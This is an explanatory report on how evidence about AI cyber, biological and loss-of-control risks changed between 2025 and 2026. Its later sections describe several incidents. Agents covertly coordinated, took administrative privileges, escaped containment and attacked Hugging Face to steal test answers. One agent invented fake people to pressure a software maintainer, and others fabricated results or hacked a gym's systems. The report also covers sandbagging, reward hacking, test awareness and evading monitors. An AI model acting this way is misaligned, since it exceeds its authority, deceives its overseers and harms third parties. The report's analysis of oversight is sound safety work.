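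With the safeguards off, the test is a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, as AISI warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But turning them off is the right choice for finding out what the model can do, and a thief who stole the model might be able to remove them anyway. The lack of defenders matters more for predicting real attacks, because a competent security team would have many chances to notice 15 hours of activity. The setup error is the most troubling of the three conditions, because AISI wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through the network. Still, the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and 23 successes in 23 completed runs are unlikely to be luck. The claim that AI can't reliably carry out a long attack no longer holds, at least against an undefended simulation.

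### Whether more capable models mean more attacks

Anthropic considered the danger from Mythos Preview so serious that it launched an initiative costing over $100 million to secure critical software. Some people thought the company had exaggerated the danger, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

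That distinction matters because an attacker needs both skills, and because finding flaws also helps defenders. By the autumn there was more evidence that AI was finding flaws in large numbers. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds at a time, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month.

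Horne expected attacks to follow and warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. When he spoke on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. They had not seen one in September either, three months after the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years.

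Several things may explain the delay. Record patching may have closed many of the flaws before anyone used them. Companies' safeguards and the US government's restrictions on some models may have kept the best tools from criminals. Attackers may also need time to change how they work, or may already have succeeded without anyone noticing. The NCSC's Dave Chismon doubts that defenders will stay ahead, because they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He thinks AI-enabled attacks will probably grow as automated defences struggle to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

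Tests outside government also show remaining limits. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware as well as on simulations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

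These results bear on whether the models should be rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the most serious level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model qualifies if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's results give some reason to doubt that GPT-6 Astra meets the first condition. Zero Energy is much closer to the second, and AISI considered its results to support OpenAI's rating for both Astra models.

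Kyle and Lutnick had none of this evidence in 2025. They were forecasting from a clear trend that had not yet produced much danger, and the company behind the strongest model of the time rated the risk as low. Their forecast was correct, and it didn't depend on special insight into hacking. AISI thinks cyber ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so anyone who expected those improvements to continue had reason to expect better cyber ability too. The evidence that AI can attack a network unaided was weak in February 2025, slightly better in June, and very strong by December 2026, but there was still no evidence of a large increase in actual attacks.

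### Biological weapons: better plans

The public evidence on biological weapons looked stronger than the evidence on cyberattacks when ministers renamed the institutes. OpenAI raised o1's rating for biological risk from "low" to "medium" but left its cyber rating at "low".

Evaluators compared o1's plans for producing known biological threats with plans written by experts with PhDs. They preferred the model's plans 72% of the time, and said these included details they could not find online. They also preferred o1's laboratory instructions to an expert's 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. This was a recent change, as earlier studies had found that people using models wrote plans no better than those they could put together from the internet.

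Bengio cautioned that although OpenAI had concluded that o1 could help experts with planning, it had not assessed whether the model would help novices. The model's laboratory instructions often left out essential safety information, so following them could have caused a serious accident. Nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with a model's help. Even government weapons programmes, with trained staff and large budgets, had failed at the later stages of turning a dangerous organism into a weapon.

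Kyle's statement in Munich that models had reached PhD level in chemistry and biology therefore had a real basis, but only in theoretical knowledge. The evidence justified concern that AI might help experts work faster, but it did not show that AI could enable an amateur to make a bioweapon. That possibility is more frightening because there are far more amateurs than experts.

### Safeguards without proof

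During 2025, three leading companies decided that their newest models needed extra protection:

| Date | Model | Company's decision on biological or chemical risk | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Raised from "low" to "medium" | Before both renamings |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | First release with the company's third level of safeguards | Between the renamings |
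| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Treated as "High capability", with extra safeguards for the first time | After both |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking | Treated as "High capability" | After both |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Set off an early warning, which led to more safeguards | After both |

The measures included filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Bengio and colleagues explain that the companies acted because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop weapons. OpenAI called its decision "precautionary" and acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic's tests had not shown that Opus 4 had reached the dangerous level either, but the company thought further tests might.

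Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one, and how much weaker depends on the tests. A company that relies on written questions can rule out the danger while its model still gets most of them wrong. Once the model answers as well as an expert, the questions can no longer rule it out, but they also can't show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory. By 2025 models had matched or passed experts on many such tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, did better than 94% of specialists at solving problems with virology procedures. The safeguards are therefore evidence partly that models had become more capable and partly that the tests had stopped being useful.

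The companies' caution is still some evidence for the new priorities. Filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate scientists, so a company has reasons not to add them just for show. But only Anthropic's decision came early enough to influence either renaming, and it came less than two weeks before Lutnick's statement, when the administration was already planning a new name.

OpenAI later used similar words about cyberattacks, saying before it released Astra that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. AISI could check this by letting the model attack a simulated network. There is no equivalent test for biological weapons, because treaties and national laws restrict the research and publishing the results could help an attacker. Researchers instead use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to judge how much the results would apply to a weapon.

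### What happens in the laboratory

Anthropic's uplift study for Claude Opus 4 found that models without safeguards gave substantially more help than the internet alone with tasks standing in for acquiring a biological weapon. Previous studies had found little or no effect. Bengio and colleagues noted that those studies were small, might not have used representative participants, and quickly went out of date as models improved. They described the overall evidence as "mixed" and asked for larger studies. The UK institute also tested planning, and reported in December 2025 that AI made people far more likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus.

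A larger study of laboratory work appeared in February 2026, too late for the second edition. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more capable or motivated than people who don't. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether participants could complete a core set of biology tasks.

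This trial is the most direct evidence so far on the question OpenAI left open with o1. It used models from mid-2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were adding safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. On these tasks, the models helped novices too little for the effect to show up clearly. That fits the older view that laboratory skill is hard to learn from written advice, and it makes the studies of planning look less alarming.

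The trial can't rule out a smaller benefit. With 153 people divided between groups, it could easily have missed a modest improvement, which might still matter if many people tried. The models were also well over a year old by December 2026, and the trial tested only novices. A trained biologist may gain more from AI, because someone with the practical skills can recognise a good suggestion and carry it out. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly helps such people or mainly helps beginners.

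Experts can also use specialised tools that design proteins or predict how a virus will change, which have medical uses but can also be misused. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards in only 3%. Another study rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source. The best-known tests from the two renamed institutes mostly deal with general-purpose models and do not cover these tools.

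### Chemical weapons

Kyle and Lutnick both named chemical weapons alongside biological ones, but researchers have studied chemical weapons much less. OpenAI based its move from "low" to "medium" on tests of biological threats. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still found that evaluators had given chemical risks less attention. Chemical weapons were therefore the least well supported of Lutnick's three examples of "demonstrable" risks. The US centre's chemistry benchmark with Scale did not appear until October 2026. The lack of research could be a reason to study chemical weapons under Bengio's test for choosing risks, but not under Lutnick's.

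In early 2025, there was moderately good evidence about whether AI could help with the knowledge and planning needed for biological weapons, but almost none about laboratory work. The evidence was better by June, after Anthropic's study and its decision to add safeguards. Since then, models have matched experts on written tests, but the best trial of novices found no clear benefit in practical work. Ministers had more evidence for worrying about biological weapons than about cyberattacks in 2025, but more for worrying about cyberattacks by the end of 2026. The case for keeping biological weapons as a high priority now depends mainly on how many people an attack could kill, because no published test shows that AI has made an attack much more likely.

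## How assessments of loss of control changed

Cyberattacks and biological weapons suit a security institute because they involve people who intend harm. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system does the damage while pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it, so there may be no human attacker to deter or arrest. An institute built around human adversaries might neglect this risk or treat the AI system as another adversary.

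### Whether "security" covers a system that nobody directed

The UK institute (AISI) takes the second approach. It counts systems that nobody told to do harm among the threats to "our collective security". In the speech announcing the institute's new name, Kyle called losing oversight of advanced AI catastrophic. A good practical argument for this approach is that security engineers routinely contain things they don't trust. They limit access, watch for odd behaviour and assume that whatever is inside will try to get out. They can do this without knowing whether they are dealing with a spy or a faulty machine.

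The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN body that Bengio co-chairs, used the same phrase in September 2026. It suggested that keeping AI safe may no longer be a job for companies alone, because a failure at one company could spread to other countries.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) comes closest to the opposite view, that a security framing pushes accidents aside. It argues for keeping loss of control separate from misuse because the danger arises inside the system, not from a person outside it. It notes that South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, while the US centre focuses mainly on weapons and cybersecurity. But the paper finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, and calls for better measurement partly to prevent governments from overreacting.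 It also accepts that loss of control and misuse overlap, since an uncontrolled system could carry out a cyberattack.

After AI agents reached real systems in the summer of 2026, companies moved quickly to contain them. But in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) thinks the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

A security framing can cover loss of control, but it doesn't oblige an institute to study it. Containment can stop an agent from doing harm without anyone learning why it tried. AISI funds research on that question through its alignment grants. The US centre's remit doesn't mention loss of control, and its October 2026 guidance treats uncontrolled agents as a type of cybersecurity incident.

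### The international report's wording

The International AI Safety Report has a section on loss of control in both full editions, and the wording changed in several places:

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios | "Hypothetical future scenarios" | "Scenarios", which the next sentence calls "hypothesised" |
| Getting control back | "No clear path to regaining control" | "Either extremely costly or impossible" |
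| Current systems | Not capable of undermining human control | "Early signs" of relevant capabilities, but not enough |
| Progress since the previous edition | "Modest advancement" | More advanced planning and undermining of oversight |
| Expert opinion on likelihood | Implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but severe enough to matter | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention |
| What a scenario requires | Capabilities, and their use against human control | Capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that allows it |

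The loss of the word "hypothetical" is probably not the biggest change, although it looks like it. Bengio used both "hypothetical" and "hypothesised" in 2025. A year later, Bengio and colleagues kept "hypothesised" and dropped "hypothetical" without giving a reason.

The new wording about regaining control could matter more. If the only way to stop a group of agents were to shut down a country's data centres for a month, the 2025 definition would arguably not apply, because there would be a clear path to regaining control. The 2026 definition would apply, because the cost would be extreme. If operators spent a day not knowing how to stop an agent and then found it easy, this might count as a loss of control at first under the 2025 definition, but not under the 2026 one.

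The clearest change concerns current systems. The International AI Safety Report 2025 stated that experts agreed existing capabilities were "insufficient to create any meaningful risk" of a system actively undermining control. The 2026 edition still stated that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, but no longer described this as the agreed view of experts. It also dropped the 2025 forecast that the necessary capabilities were unlikely to arrive within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, and said only that the timing was uncertain.

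The account of expert opinion changed in the other direction. The 2025 edition mentions experts who consider loss of control likely, and the 2026 edition does not. Neither edition gives the number of experts who hold each view, and the later one may summarise the same disagreement in fewer words, so the change does not show that experts became less worried.

Both editions concentrate on "active" loss of control, in which a system works against the people overseeing it. In the "passive" kind, people hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer supervise those decisions in practice. For example, a bank's staff might approve whatever its lending system recommends because checking takes too long. The 2025 edition explained passive loss of control in its section on the subject, but the 2026 edition moved it to a footnote, which refers readers to the new section on human autonomy. The main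 text now covers only the active kind, which more closely resembles a security threat because it involves something like an adversary.

### The evidence behind the changes

In 2025 much of the case for concern was still theoretical. Bengio described two ways training can give a system a goal that nobody wanted. First, the feedback can reward the wrong thing. When people had too little time to check an AI system's summaries, their feedback taught it to write summaries that were more convincing but increasingly false, some with invented quotations. Second, the system can learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin always appeared in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old place.

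A wrong goal alone isn't enough to cause a loss of control. Some mathematical models suggest that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would also have a reason to avoid supervision, because a supervisor might interfere. For example, a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Bengio treated these models cautiously. Some of the most important ones falsely assume that a system is equally likely to draw any lesson consistent with its training. Researchers also can't directly observe whether a language model has goals at all.

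Some of the evidence was experimental. Before OpenAI released o1, an outside organisation tested the model and reported that it had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", or getting round human oversight to achieve a goal. In general, though, the evidence consisted of rudimentary abilities and odd behaviour, such as an early chatbot telling a philosophy professor it could blackmail him.

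By October 2025 the emphasis had moved to oversight. In the foreword to the first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio wrote that the training techniques that let systems reason step by step and work alone for longer had also made those systems harder to oversee.

The 2026 edition relies much more on experiments. The most important new finding is that models can increasingly tell a test from real use. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes noted in its written reasoning that a task might be a test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio had raised this a year earlier as a mostly theoretical worry, comparing it to a dog that learns to stay off the sofa only while its owner is home.

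Bengio and colleagues also reported more "reward hacking", in which a model uses a loophole to earn a good score without doing the task. Developers can train models to do this less, but penalising the behaviour sometimes teaches a model to hide it. These results make it harder to find out whether a model would seize control, though they don't show that it would. This difficulty is a good reason for the 2026 edition's less confident wording.

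The same edition also included reassuring evidence. Agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to obstacles. In one laboratory study, a model copied files it treated as its own code and weights to a new server, but models could not reliably complete other steps in self-replication, such as passing an identity check to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded that sustained independent operation was not yet feasible, though the length of task that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

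The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists ten abilities that could help a system undermine control, including offensive hacking. The 2026 edition lists seven and omits hacking, although the text mentions it briefly. The omission now looks unfortunate because hacking was central to the most serious incident so far, which happened five months later.

### The incidents of 2026

That incident happened at OpenAI. According to the Center for AI Safety, it began in May, when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed for a hacking test. The model tried to request the file from other models. Agents in separate tests were soon leaving each other messages and helping each other, without OpenAI's knowledge. Some gained administrative privileges on company systems, and on 4 July a change they had made caused an outage.

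OpenAI revoked the privileges, removed the messaging platform and kept training the models. Within days the agents had found another way to build a message board. They then got into internal networks and onto the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Records of their reasoning suggest that some agents recognised they were exceeding the scope of the test and continued anyway. This became public in July. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's models had also got out of internal testing.

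Three researchers from the testing organisation METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating AI agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Greenblatt, one of the three, counts about 1,200 agents between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) refers to thousands of agents and more than 70,000 messages, though the two counts may cover different periods. OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company had still not disclosed everything.

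AISI had a smaller incident of its own in late July. It was testing seven models on hacking challenges, and had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to imitate what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented fake people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

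Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because some agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, and most of the out-of-scope actions belonged to one connected effort. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. But faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

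AISI's case fits poorly with an account of risk that focuses on human attackers. Its staff set up the test to learn what a criminal could do with these models, and the test led to attempted harm that nobody had directed.

Other incidents took longer to become known. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government had not heard about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

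Earlier, in May 2026, METR had published a report on agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in some of these the agents invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Members of the public had similar experiences on a smaller scale. One man asked an agent to book him into a gym class, and it hacked the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list.

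### Which incidents were a loss of control

As far as the public record shows, none of these incidents meets the international report's definition. People stopped the agents, and doing so was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues had also distinguished loss of control from "current instances of AI behaving in unintended or undesirable ways", which describes most of these cases. The gym booking, the actions during AISI's tests and METR's 44 incidents are lesser failures than loss of control. From what is known about the Medicare breach, it is too. There is no sign that any of OpenAI's 19 cases went further than the attack on Hugging Face.

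The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because other bodies use different definitions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". This definition does not require that control be hard to regain. OpenAI's first attempt to constrain its agents lasted only a few days, so by this looser definition it arguably lost control for a while. The panel found that the main risk factors had come together. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

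Those risk factors are close to the three conditions in the 2026 edition. Bengio listed a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it, and said that all three had now occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory". But the panel's condition on capability is easier to meet. The agents were capable enough to break into another company, whereas the international report requires capabilities that could allow a system to undermine human control. People stopped these agents, which is some evidence that they lacked those capabilities.

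The attack nevertheless made parts of the February edition outdated. That edition had found that troubling behaviour appeared in rudimentary forms in laboratories, and that models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. In July, a large group of agents cooperated for days, after weeks of contact that nobody at OpenAI had noticed.

Later assessments disagree about how much this matters. An investigator writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Casper and Mindermann still held that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control, but they cited the international report for this rather than making a new judgement. They also called assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". The October paper that found weak plausibility appeared three months after the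 attack. Informed opinion therefore seems almost as divided as in January 2025, although people now have real incidents to discuss.

### Models become harder to monitor

If developers can't be sure how an agent will behave, they need to notice when it misbehaves. They commonly use a second AI model to read the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and to block anything harmful. In May 2026 AISI published a study, largely a forecast, of how this oversight might weaken. The study drew on 25 interviews with experts, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

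In December the institute had measurements. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives several examples:

- Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.
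- They have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when someone asks them to.
- When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.
- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

The second and third results show what models can do when told to, but give little evidence of what they would do unprompted. The fourth is a large change from early 2026, when Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading models were only "starting to reliably" show this kind of awareness. If a model suspects a test in nearly every case, it may behave well in all of them, and evaluators then learn little about how it behaves outside tests.

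This weakens one of the main reasons for thinking loss of control implausible, although none of it is itself a loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report cites sceptics who argue either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The second argument was stronger when models wrote down more of their reasoning.

### How governments responded

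AISI wrote that the incidents pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape", because harm may now come from agents that exceed their authority during internal testing, as well as from people who misuse models on the market. In response, it paused its most dangerous cyber tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed its test design, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

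These are ordinary security measures, and they would probably have prevented much of what happened in July, but they would not change what an agent tries to do. AISI's agents misused internet access that staff had given them rather than breaking out of the test environment, so stronger containment would have made no difference unless someone had also removed that access. The researchers Axios cites think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The UN panel agrees that basic cybersecurity failed at OpenAI, but considers it more serious that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

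In the US, members of Congress reacted faster than the administration. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of three companies to pause AI development. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The bill fits the international report's definition of loss of control because it aims to ensure that developers can regain control. But OpenAI could already revoke its agents' privileges, and did so once it knew about them. Its main difficulty was that it had not noticed them for weeks, and a kill switch would have been little use until it did.

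In August, the White House presented companies with an unpublished framework for evaluating what models can do in cyberattacks. Trump's voluntary safety pact of September relies on the companies to police themselves. The summer's events give mixed evidence on whether self-policing could work. Anthropic and Meta found break-ins by their own models once they looked for them, and OpenAI let outside investigators in. But the two companies looked only after the attack on Hugging Face, and the Australian government learned of the breach of its own portal about three months after it happened.

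Other governments put loss of control into binding or semi-official rules in 2025, before any of these incidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 lists it among the "critical safety incidents" that leading developers should report, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess. The same paper found no common, clear definition of the term in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. Companies and regulators could therefore easily disagree about whether an incident like the one in July counts.
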